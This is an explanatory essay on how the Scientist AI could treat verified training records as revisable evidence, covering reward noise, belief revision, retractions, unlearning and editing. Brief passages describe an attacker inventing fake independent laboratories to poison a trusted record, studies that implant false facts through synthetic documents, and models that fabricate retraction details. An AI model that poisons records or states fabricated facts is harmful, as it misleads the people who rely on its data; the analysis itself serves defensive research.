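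How much harm errors do depends heavily on whether they are random. If the checker wrongly accepts a share a of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share b of correct ones, then on average

reward for a correct answer − reward for an incorrect answer = (1 − b) − a

Training depends on the difference between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers, because the model's answers are compared with each other. If the checker misjudges 40% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones at random, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.6 and incorrect ones 0.4. Training still makes correct answers more likely, but more slowly. At a 50% error rate, the two averages are equal, so training no longer favors correct answers.

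Experiments roughly agree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, includes one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. But a different model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, which the formula doesn't predict. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while systematic errors, even at a low rate, can do lasting damage if the model can learn to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepts.

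An error in the answer key is systematic because the correct answer scores 0 and the listed wrong answer scores 1 every time the question comes up. In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained a model entirely on answers they had marked as incorrect, and it came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. For a while, even systematic errors seemed to matter little.

This result had two problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that such gains came mainly from the model having already memorised the test questions. On new questions, only correct rewards helped consistently. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software had failed to recognise the same answer in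 a different format.

When Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained the model again, its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with a clean key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The wrong answers had come from the same model, so training with that key rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. A database that contains a popular misconception also found in the training text could have the same effect.

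Another test used a dataset for turning questions into database queries, which contained errors that people had made in ordinary work. In a sample of 600 entries, 372 needed correction. Models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

Smaller shares of wrong answers did much less damage, which supports Bengio's expectation about a small percentage of error. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, training with 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 1.5%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that most models trained with up to 30% wrong answers scored close to those trained with none.

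However, these are average scores on other questions, so they don't show what the model learned about the questions with wrong answer keys. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also found that Llama learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones. A model could learn from a wrong entry that a toxic compound is harmless and still do well on a chemistry exam.

### How much of this applies to the Scientist AI?

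Most of these experiments finetuned an existing language model, often on a narrow set of documents. LawZero wants to train its Predictor from scratch, on a broad dataset and with a different objective, so the percentages won't carry over. They apply more directly to the larger existing models that LawZero also plans to finetune.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a tiny model from scratch on an artificial task. Each variable stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question was whether that number appeared in a list of eight. The model again learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier training on internet text. It was weak, though statistically very clear. The definitions stopped making any difference here once the training data included enough questions to give the model plenty of direct evidence about each variable. This is encouraging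 for well-studied quantities like the speed of light, but less so for an obscure compound that appears in a single database.

The Predictor's different objective should help with communication acts. An ordinary model learns to predict the words of a claim, which is probably why warnings around the claim have so little effect. The Predictor would instead learn to estimate whether the claim is true.

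The objective makes the problem worse for errors in the verified tier. An ordinary model isn't told to treat any document as certain, and the one that learned the inverse-cube law could still recognise it as false when asked to look for the mistake. If that law were in the verified tier, the Predictor's target probability for it would be 1, and training would penalise the model for noticing the mistake.

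## How can measurements anchor beliefs and still be revised?

A designer doesn't have to give trusted records probability 1. Neurath's sailors and Chang's thermometer makers relied on things they were willing to replace, and statisticians, logicians and programmers have worked out ways for a machine to do the same.

### Record the reading, infer the quantity

The smallest change is to the wording of the records. Engineers would admit "thermometer 12 displayed 38.4 at 08:05 on 3 March" as fact and leave the child's temperature for the model to infer. Statisticians call the link between the two a *measurement-error model*. A simple version extends the equation for one thermometer to many thermometers and children:

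rᵢⱼ = xᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where i stands for the child and j for the thermometer, x is the true temperature, b is the thermometer's systematic error, or bias, and e is the random error. Only the readings r are in the records, and the other three are latent variables with priors.

Say that random errors are typically about 0.2 degrees and biases about 0.3 degrees in either direction (the figures are invented). If the model knows little else about the child, n readings from one thermometer leave an uncertainty of

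√(0.3² + 0.2²/n)

The uncertainty is 0.36 degrees for one reading and 0.30 for a hundred. A model without the bias term would give 0.02 degrees for a hundred readings, which is 15 times too small.

The bias term also lets one discovery correct many beliefs. If a nurse compares thermometer 12 with a laboratory instrument whose bias is only about 0.05 degrees, and thermometer 12 reads 0.4 higher on average, the model should attribute nearly all of the gap to thermometer 12:

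0.4 × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.05²) = 0.39

Every temperature the model inferred from thermometer 12 alone then falls by about 0.39 degrees, even if there are thousands, and no record has to change. If the database had stored the temperatures themselves as facts, someone would have had to find and rewrite each one.

Instruments can also share a bias. If a hospital calibrates all its thermometers against one faulty standard, each thermometer's bias bⱼ becomes s + dⱼ, where s is the standard's error and dⱼ is the thermometer's own. Using more thermometers averages out the dⱼ terms but leaves s unchanged. The model can allow for this shared error only if each reading's provenance includes the calibration.

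The main difficulty is that readings alone fix only the sum x + b of the true temperature and the instrument's bias. If every temperature is raised by 0.4 and every bias lowered by 0.4, the model fits the readings equally well. Separating the two takes outside information, such as a bath of melting ice or an instrument that works on another principle. Someone also has to write the error model. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) describes remodeling a system to account for such uncertainties as ideal but rarely easy. It adds that physicists usually assume a bell curve for the error without specifying how the error enters the process that produced the data. Much of the scientific literature can't be modeled this way because it reports results without the readings.

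### What does "80% sure" mean?

When only results are available, engineers could still enter them as *soft evidence*, which changes a probability without forcing it to 0 or 1. The two standard ways to do this can give very different answers.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed one in 1965 for cases like judging the color of a cloth by candlelight. If q is the probability that a reasoner now gives to an uncertain observation E, then for any other statement H

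new P(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E)

With q = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents Jeffrey's rule as a generalization of it.

Judea Pearl's method, *virtual evidence*, starts from the strength of the evidence and not from the final probability of E:

new odds of E = old odds of E × λ, with λ = P(signal | E) / P(signal | not E)

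The signal is whatever the reasoner received, such as a glimpse in poor light. The reasoner then calculates the probability of H from the new probability of E, using the same sum as in Jeffrey's rule.

Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, compares them on a medical test. One person in 100 has a disease. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. A clear positive result therefore means a 15% chance of disease, and a clear negative about 0.1%. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. Under Jeffrey's rule the chance of disease is

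0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 12%

Pearl's method gives only 3%. In this method, "80%" means that the glimpse was four times as likely with a positive result as with a negative one. About 6% of tests come out positive, so a factor of four raises the probability of a positive result to only 20%.

Which answer is right depends on what "80% certain" means. Jeffrey's rule fits a person who has already taken into account how rare positives are, while Pearl's fits a person who is reporting only how strong the evidence from the glimpse was. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's as improving it, but admits that this guidance is still vague.

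A laboratory's "±" is ambiguous in the same way. In Munk and colleagues' example, someone times a falling ball at 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds to work out the strength of gravity. The entry could describe the probable values of the true time, which calls for Jeffrey's rule. It could also mean that the clock displayed 0.5 and that such clocks' readings scatter by 0.05 around the true time, which calls for Pearl's virtual evidence. Munk and colleagues show that Jeffrey's rule can contradict the model it is supposed to update, whereas virtual evidence never does.

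For a verified tier, Pearl's method seems the better default because a training set has no natural order, and the result of Jeffrey's rule depends on order. If one database puts the probability that a compound is harmless at 99% and another puts it at 10%, Jeffrey's rule leaves the model with whichever figure it processes last. Pearl's method multiplies the two ratios, 99 and 1/9, and gets 11 in either order. It also takes account of base rates. In a class of chemicals where nine in ten are toxic, a record of "harmless" with λ = 99 yields odds of 99 × 1/9 = 11, or 92%, because a swapped sample is a more likely explanation for the record there. The exception is a result that already includes such background knowledge, since multiplying by the prior would count it twice.

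### The toxic compound at 99%

The false record that listed a toxic compound as harmless did its damage because the model could not doubt it. Let F again be "this compound is harmless", with a prior of 0.5, but let the verified tier be wrong 1% of the time. The record then gives F odds of 99 to 1. An honest toxicologist like Ana is right with probability 0.86, so each independent report that the compound is toxic multiplies the odds of F by 0.14/0.86. (Ben, who wrongly agreed with the database, is left out here.)

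| Independent dissenters | Probability of F | Probability that each dissenter is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

When the record was certain, these columns stayed at 1 and 0.29 however many toxicologists objected. Now that the record is uncertain, it still outweighs any single toxicologist, and Ana loses almost as much credibility as before if she alone objects. But with four dissenters, the probability of F falls close to zero, and Ana's credibility is slightly higher than it was at the start.

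If the other three copied Ana, the four reports count as one and F stays at 0.94. Counting copies as one report keeps the soft tier protected against rumors, so the most important judgment in the calculation is whether the reports are independent.

The soft record also removes the invented conspiracy. With ten dissenters and a certain record, the model concluded with 98% probability that all ten had copied a single report, from a starting suspicion of one in a million. With a 1% error rate it has a better explanation available:

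- record wrong, ten independent reports: 0.01 × 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.002
- record right, all ten copied: 0.99 × 0.000001 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0000001

The probability of copying is now less than one in 10,000.

### Giving measurements up last

Logicians reached a similar position without probabilities. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what their successors call the AGM model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set K of sentences, together with everything that follows from them. To accept a new sentence p, the reasoner first removes enough to stop K implying "not p", and then adds p:

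K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The symbol ÷ stands for removing a belief, which should disturb the others as little as possible. Logic alone does not determine which beliefs to give up. Suppose a model believes that the instrument displayed a low number for the sample labeled with a compound's name, that the label was right, and that a low number means a compound is harmless. If it then learns that the compound is toxic, it must drop at least one of these beliefs. Gärdenfors's solution is to rank beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, meaning how valuable each one is to inquiry, and to give up the least entrenched first. In this example, that would surely be the belief that the label was right.

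Under this scheme, designers could rank measurements high so that the model gives up lower-ranked beliefs first. The measurements would still be open to revision, because one of Gärdenfors's postulates reserves the highest rank for logical truths, much as Cromwell's rule reserves probability 1 for them.

Gärdenfors ranked laws of nature above individual facts because laws explain more, so he would not put single measurements near the top. His ranking is mostly compatible with a verified tier that admits measurements and keeps theories out, as long as readings are kept separate from results. A reading almost always contradicts a law only when combined with assumptions about cables, labels and calibration, and those assumptions deserve the lowest rank.

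The AGM model has several weaknesses as an engineering plan. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that the model gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from, and that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. The model also always accepts new information, however entrenched the belief it contradicts, and stops giving that information priority as soon as the next piece arrives. A false record that reached the tier late would therefore displace true ones. Later "non-prioritized" versions let the reasoner reject an input that is not credible enough. Unless something adjusts the ranking after each report, evidence also does not accumulate as it does in the table above.

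The model also keeps no record of where a belief came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source says that she did have a child. Under one of the AGM postulates, the reader should now again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, but a sensible reader would not, because both beliefs came from the novel.

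### Keeping track of what rests on what

Computer scientists had dealt with the Cleopatra problem years before the AGM model. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described programs that store a justification with every belief, so that they can find the assumptions behind it. When someone withdraws an assumption, the program follows the links and drops every belief that depended on it, except those with another intact justification.

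In the case of the swapped samples, "the compound is harmless" would rest on a reading and on the assumption that the laboratory labeled batch 7 correctly. "The town's water is safe" might rest on that belief and, separately, on tests of the water itself. Withdrawing the assumption about batch 7 removes the first belief but not the second, which the water tests still support.

Johan de Kleer extended the idea in *An Assumption Based TMS* (1986). His system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so a user can see what would follow if batch 7 were mislabeled before deciding whether it was. The labels can become very large, since 30 assumptions have more than a billion possible combinations.

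Without help, language models often abandon a conclusion when they lose one reason for it, even if the remaining evidence still supports it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. Candidate B had both priority and the highest score, and every model chose B. When the researchers withdrew B's priority, B was still the right answer because it had the highest score, but accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. In cases where the withdrawal should have changed the answer, accuracy was 93.1%. Letting the models reason briefly in writing raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to check the remaining evidence added only about three points on average across four tasks. Training on such cases helped much more, but the improvement carried over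 only modestly to other kinds of problem.

Several recent systems therefore keep the links outside the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built what they describe as a truth maintenance system for the memory of AI agents. When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the software marks the old address as superseded. It marks restaurant tips that depended on that address as either needing verification or only of historical interest. On 300 test questions, the system was right 99% of the time, against 90% for the best alternative. The main gain came from checking whether a question assumed something out of date. Following the links further cut the errors from 11 to 3, a difference that could be due to chance.

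Wang and colleagues supplied the links by hand, and inferring them from ordinary text remains unsolved. The verifier in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) also needs to be given the true dependencies. With them, it can find every claim in a conversation that a retraction affects, directly or indirectly, in under a microsecond. This requirement is less of an obstacle for measurements than for conversation, because laboratories can log calibrations and processing steps as they happen.

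Provenance labels alone may help less than one would hope. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, added them to a very small language model, along with a store of beliefs and rules for revising it. The system could accept a correction to a firmly held belief only if a separate document store supported it. It accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false ones. The labels made the system more cautious about inferred and second-hand claims and reduced confident falsehoods from 3.0% to 1.8%, a smaller improvement than Cochinescu had targeted.

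### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Past disputes show when scientists should reject a measurement. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles with very little mass that can pass through rock, had traveled the 730 kilometers from CERN to a laboratory in Italy in about 60 nanoseconds less than light would have taken. The result was based on more than 15,000 detections, and the time difference was six standard deviations from zero. If the result was correct, it contradicted relativity.

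Six standard deviations rule out bad luck, but not a bias. Say the chance that neutrinos outrun light by this amount is one in a million, and the chance that an unnoticed fault shifts the timing by 60 nanoseconds is one in a thousand (both figures are invented). Both explanations make the result about equally likely, so a fault remains a thousand times more probable. In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and again got about 60 nanoseconds. This ruled out a mistake about the shape of the pulses, but did not test the parts of the timing system that both runs shared.

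The fault was in one of those parts, a fiber-optic cable that was not fully screwed in and delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A clock that ran slightly off partly offset the delay. The team confirmed the date and size of the shift using cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighboring detector over several years. It could then correct the old data, which reduced the 60-nanosecond discrepancy to 6.5 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 11. Other detectors in the same laboratory also found neutrinos traveling at the speed of light, within their errors.

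Physicists were right to doubt the faster-than-light neutrino result before anyone had found the loose cable. But the same reasoning had misled many of them a year earlier, when they doubted the muon measurement of the proton's radius. A strong prior is a reason to look for a fault, but researchers must be willing to conclude that there isn't one.

### Satellites that drifted

A slower dispute concerned the temperature of the lower atmosphere. Since late 1978, instruments on American weather satellites have recorded microwaves from oxygen in the air, and their strength depends on temperature. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville turned these readings into a temperature record. In the mid-1990s it showed slight cooling, while thermometers at the surface showed warming.

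In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel pointed out in *Nature* that the satellites were slowly losing height, which changed their viewing angle and created a false cooling. Correcting for this alone changed the trend from −0.05 to +0.07 °C per decade. The time of day when each satellite passed overhead also drifted. One that started in the early afternoon might pass hours later after some years, making ordinary evening cooling look like a change in climate. Christy and Spencer had corrected for this, but in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed in *Science* that their correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Christy and Spencer accepted the point, and their trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade.

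The microwave readings stayed the same throughout, while the model that turned them into temperatures was revised. Several groups could test that model because they all had the readings.

The reasons for these corrections matter as much as their size. Scientists can use tracking data to work out a satellite's height and the time of day it passes overhead, without looking at any thermometer. The correction for lost height would have been just as necessary if it had widened the gap with the surface record. Someone who doubts a measurement only because they dislike the result has no such independent evidence, and acting on that doubt produces the bandwagon effect that kept the measured speed of light at the wrong value.

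### Did NASA's computers throw away the ozone hole?

NASA's software flagged the low ozone values over Antarctica as suspect but kept the readings, and in 1984 NASA's scientists were already comparing them with the South Pole record, which was mistaken. A popular story wrongly claims that the software discarded the values as errors and that nobody at NASA noticed the hole until British scientists found it from the ground.

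Flagging a reading but keeping it is a crude way to treat it as soft evidence. The value has less influence, and someone can restore it later. The values in this case were kept, not deleted as the popular story says.

The satellite had thousands of readings and the station only a few, but the satellite's readings all came from one instrument, so their number added little evidence, and in the table they count as a single conflicting source. The British measurements were stronger evidence than another year of satellite data would have been, because they came from a different kind of instrument and Joseph Farman's group had checked its own low values with a second one. Once these measurements were combined with the station's corrected data, no evidence still supported the 1983 record.

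### Where would the error rates come from?

Calculating any of these probabilities requires an error rate. Engineers can estimate it by auditing records, but a modest audit cannot show that the rate is very small. If they check 300 records against the original laboratory notebooks and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records checked. Showing that fewer than one record in a million is wrong would take about three million checks with no mistakes found.

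The tier's exact error rate does not matter much. If it is 0.1% rather than 1%, four independent dissenters bring F down to 0.41, and a fifth brings it to 0.10. Underestimating the rate by a factor of ten means that between one and two extra dissenters are needed to reach the same F, but if the rate is set to zero, no number of dissenters is enough.

The assumed error rate should differ by type of record. For measurement results, the disagreements that Bailey counted and CODATA's practice of enlarging uncertainties when results conflict are starting points for setting it. A model could also learn the rates from how well sources agree, but it would need some anchor outside that agreement, because ten sources that are always wrong about yes-or-no questions agree as perfectly as ten that are always right.

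### Explaining away unwelcome data

A model that is allowed to doubt its instruments can do so whenever their readings conflict with its beliefs. How serious this danger is depends on the model's prior for instrument bias. A prior that makes large biases nearly impossible would, given Bailey's data, leave the model overconfident, while one that makes them likely would let it dismiss almost any measurement.

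Independent measurements make it harder for a model to dismiss contradictory evidence as instrument error. A hidden fault with a probability of 1% could plausibly explain one contradictory result, but explaining three from unrelated instruments would require three such faults, with a joint probability of one in a million. A proposed bias should also have other effects that researchers can check, as OPERA's loose cable implied a shift in the cosmic-ray data. Auditors could check whether a model's corrections move results toward its earlier predictions. If nearly all of them do, the model is probably searching for faults only when results contradict those predictions.

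### Who may change the tier?

Anyone who can revise a trusted record can also corrupt it. In the table, an attacker who invents four laboratories that look independent could reduce a true record from 99% to 7%. A certain record would have been immune. (An attacker who got one false entry into a certain tier, on the other hand, would never have to do anything else.)

In Cochinescu's system, a user can rewrite any weakly held belief, even when the document store contradicts the user. Cochinescu discloses this as a deliberate limit on the design's scope. For scientific data it would be a serious flaw, because a model's beliefs about obscure compounds are weakly held.

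Most of the remedies concern institutions and record-keeping. In the Google DeepMind paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific and historical knowledge that groups of libraries and universities would maintain as ground truth. They also want cryptographic signatures that show who produced what, and public logs of corrections. They favor systems that stay open to revision, so their ground truth would be protected but still correctable, unlike a set of premises with probability 1.

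A correction should also add to the record without overwriting the original measurement. When Wang and colleagues tested a method in which a language model rewrote old memories in place, the system answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because the earlier values were gone. Similarly, an auditor couldn't check a measurement that had been overwritten, whether or not the person who changed it was honest.

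### The case for fixing some findings

Some philosophers think this caution goes too far for the best-established science. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers argues that scientists have discovered many facts that no future research will overturn, such as that the Sun is a star and that smoking causes cancer. His test is sociological. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim a fact, and they must form a large, international and diverse community. Vickers argues that no claim has met this standard and later been overturned.

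This is a better test than the 99.9% popular agreement that Rob Wiblin sketched for the Scientist AI. In 1500 it would have excluded the belief that the Sun moves around the Earth, because no large and diverse scientific community had examined that belief. Continental drift is a harder case, because many geologists rejected it until the 1960s. Vickers replies that opinion against it was never united enough to meet his standard, especially outside the United States. He may have drawn the standard to fit the history, though it is hard to name a claim that clearly met it and later proved false.

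If Vickers is right, holding such claims fixed would almost never do harm, and it would protect a model when it misjudges whether sources are independent. Tobacco companies funded a lot of research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. A model that mistook a dozen such studies for independent, honest work could abandon a true belief even if it started out almost certain. With an error rate of one in a billion, it takes twelve dissenters like Ana to bring a claim's probability below 50%.

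But that is also an argument for a tiny error rate rather than zero. Twelve honest, independent refutations of something on Vickers's list would be astonishing, and a model should be able to detect them. Engineers could address the tobacco problem directly by limiting the combined weight of studies that share a funder.

Vickers's examples also fit badly with a tier that admits measured values and treats theories as hearsay. They are broad scientific claims supported by many independent lines of evidence. For example, it is much more certain that smoking causes cancer than that any published figure for how many cancers it causes is right.

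## Can a fact be withdrawn after a model has learned it?

Suppose that auditors discover the swapped samples and delete the record that listed the toxic compound as harmless. This corrects the database but doesn't change any model already trained on it. Such a model may still repeat the record, treat it as true, and hold conclusions that followed from it, such as that the town's water is safe and that Ana is unreliable. A remedy can stop the model from repeating the record while the model still treats it as true, or stop the model from treating it as true while leaving those conclusions in place.

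Simple statistics can forget a record exactly. If ten temperature readings average 38.0 and one of them, a 39.8, turns out to be invented, the average of the other nine is

(10 × 38.0 − 39.8) / 9 = 37.8

In 2015 Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang used this idea to make some simple learning algorithms forget, by rewriting them as sums from which a program can subtract a record. Nobody can do this with a neural network, because each training step depends on the ones before it:

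new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the loss on the current records rises fastest, and it depends on the weights before the update. A false record therefore changes the training step that uses it and, slightly, every later step. The weights it changes also store many other facts.

### Do models know which papers journals have retracted?

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models' training data ran until at least nine months later, and the articles were among the retracted articles with the most attention online. The models could not search the web. GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%.

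The models had learned about a few of the retractions. All three recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced an overlap of less than one. But their explanations were often wrong. For a retracted paper on superconductivity, Gemma gave fabricated data as the reason, but according to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

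False claims of retraction were rare. Thelwall also tested 34,070 articles from eight journals and found 55 false claims when the models had the full text, about 0.1% of the usable answers. One of these included a fabricated retraction notice with a finding of plagiarism. The models also could not have identified bad papers by reading them. When Thelwall asked whether articles contained "clear errors", Gemma's answer was yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal.

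*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. It wrote 30 reports on each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. This is partly excusable, because the prompt didn't ask about retractions and some of the retractions came after the model's training data ended. In a more direct follow-up, the researchers took 61 claims from retracted articles, excluding articles retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each claim was true. It answered positively about two thirds of the time.

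AI tools that search the web still often mishandle retracted papers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools in mid-2025, including search-based ones such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. They asked five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, ranging from a general overview of the topic to why the journal had retracted the article. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Perplexity did so for 5 and Copilot for 4. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed specifically for research, did so for none. The scoring was strict, since calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong, but SciSpace also included retracted articles without a warning in its overviews of 8 of the 15 topics.

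All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the three open-weight models were trained on data from after the retractions, so training on more recent internet data is not enough by itself to remove retracted claims from a model.

### Retraining without the record

The most thorough remedy is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch. This removes the mention, the fact and the consequences, but only if someone also deletes the copies. A toxicity value, for example, may also appear in review articles, other databases and practice questions that a language model wrote from the original entry.

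*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining from scratch as often prohibitively expensive. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. With 20 parts, deleting a record means retraining only one of the 20 models. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, so the method is poorly suited to a system meant to connect evidence from every field.

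Developers train new models regularly anyway, so they could save up withdrawals for the next one. The delay would hardly matter for an obscure constant, but for the toxic compound, someone would have to stop the current model from answering questions about it in the meantime.

### What the Scientist AI paper provides

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues contains no procedure for removing a record. Each later training run uses a larger dataset that includes everything in the original. A false record in the original dataset therefore keeps probability 1 in every later run, even if a retraction notice is added as a communication act.

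The mathematics would allow a withdrawal, though. If engineers delete F, the correct answer to a question y becomes

P₀(y | D without F)

Training a new network on the dataset without a fact F removes every consequence of F and keeps whatever other evidence supports. Continuing to train the old network on the reduced dataset should, in principle, lead to the same result given enough computation, because the training loss reaches its minimum only at the posterior for the dataset in use. That posterior is a well-defined target, which ordinary language models lack, but it is unknown whether a real network would get close to it with a reasonable amount of computation.

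The design also limits the reasons for deleting a record. Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers, and that the dataset serve as a purely epistemic input. If engineers deleted records because the resulting predictions had unwelcome effects, those effects would influence training through the data. Engineers can therefore withdraw a toxicity value because the sample was swapped, but not because a manufacturer's sales fell.

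### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the training step, adjusting the weights to make the original answer less probable. Researchers developed these methods mainly for private and copyrighted text, where it is enough that the model can no longer produce the text.

A model can often work out a deleted fact from others. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that they have the same parents. They therefore tested three ways of choosing what to delete, using 100 facts about Harry Potter characters that each model knew. The first deletes only the target facts, and the second also deletes everything that supports them. The third, their own method, finds the chains of facts that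 lead to each target and deletes just enough links to break every chain, preferring links in which the model is least confident.

With gradient ascent, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave these results:

| Facts deleted | Weakening of the supporting chains (0 to 1) | Answers on neighbouring facts unchanged | Score on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Targets only | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
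| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and selected links | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |

Deleting all the support ruined the model. Selecting which links to delete avoided the collapse, but it left nearly a third of the support in place and still lowered the reasoning score. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B held up better, but its average score for weakened chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. One badly calibrated instrument could easily produce thousands of false records, so a real withdrawal could involve far more targets. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that current methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to destroy general performance.

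Even a perfect version would be the wrong tool for a false measurement, because this kind of unlearning works backwards from a fact to the premises that support it. If the model has learned other evidence that the compound is harmless, such as that similar compounds are, that evidence may be sound and should stay. Withdrawing the record requires working forwards to the conclusions about the water and about Ana, and breaking the chains that lead to F does not remove those conclusions. Unlearning therefore removes the mention fairly reliably and the fact less reliably, and it is not designed to remove the conclusions drawn from the fact.

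### Editing the weights

Model editing replaces a fact with another one. The best-known method, ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. When the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, the layer receives a vector k that represents the tower and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a vector that carries information about it. ROME calculates a new matrix W′ such that

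W′k = v

where v is a vector that leads the model to answer "Rome" instead of "Paris". It chooses W′ so as to disturb the results for other subjects as little as possible.

Editing is meant to replace a fact the model has learned, but related facts often fail to change with it. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, for example, the model should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods did not consistently change such related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Slocum and colleagues, who implanted false facts firmly with synthetic documents, found that direct editing did not implant facts deeply.

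An edit also requires a replacement fact, which the auditors have if they retest the compound and find it toxic. But if they know only that somebody mixed up the samples, the model should become uncertain, and ROME has no obvious value vector v for that. At best, then, editing removes the fact and some of its consequences.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

Data attribution estimates which training records influenced an answer. It removes nothing, but it could show engineers where a withdrawn record had an effect. The standard tool is the *influence function*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017. It estimates how much the loss on an answer would change if the developer had trained without a given record:

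change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(record)

Here n is the number of training records, the two g's are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the record, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. A large positive value means that the model would assign the answer a lower probability without the record. Nobody can calculate H exactly for a large network, but in 2023 Anthropic researchers applied an approximation to models with up to 52 billion weights.

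The formula assumes that removing the record would change the weights only slightly. This is reasonable for one record among billions, but less so for a whole database from a faulty instrument. If a false value appears in 500 places, each copy may also look unimportant on its own. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes the simpler approach of searching the training data for passages that match an answer word for word. It can quickly find a quoted toxicity value, but it would miss the conclusion that the town's water is safe if no document had stated it in those words.

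### Keeping measurements outside the model

The remaining option is to keep individual measurements out of the training data. Software looks them up in a store when someone asks a question and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A versioned store keeps every earlier value with its dates, so a curator can withdraw the toxicity result in seconds and still see what the store contained last March.

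Models are much better at using a retraction label in the prompt than at recalling a retraction from training. Thelwall's set of 34,070 articles accidentally included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the three models identified them as retracted in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but that rate is far above the 12% to 18% they identified from memory.

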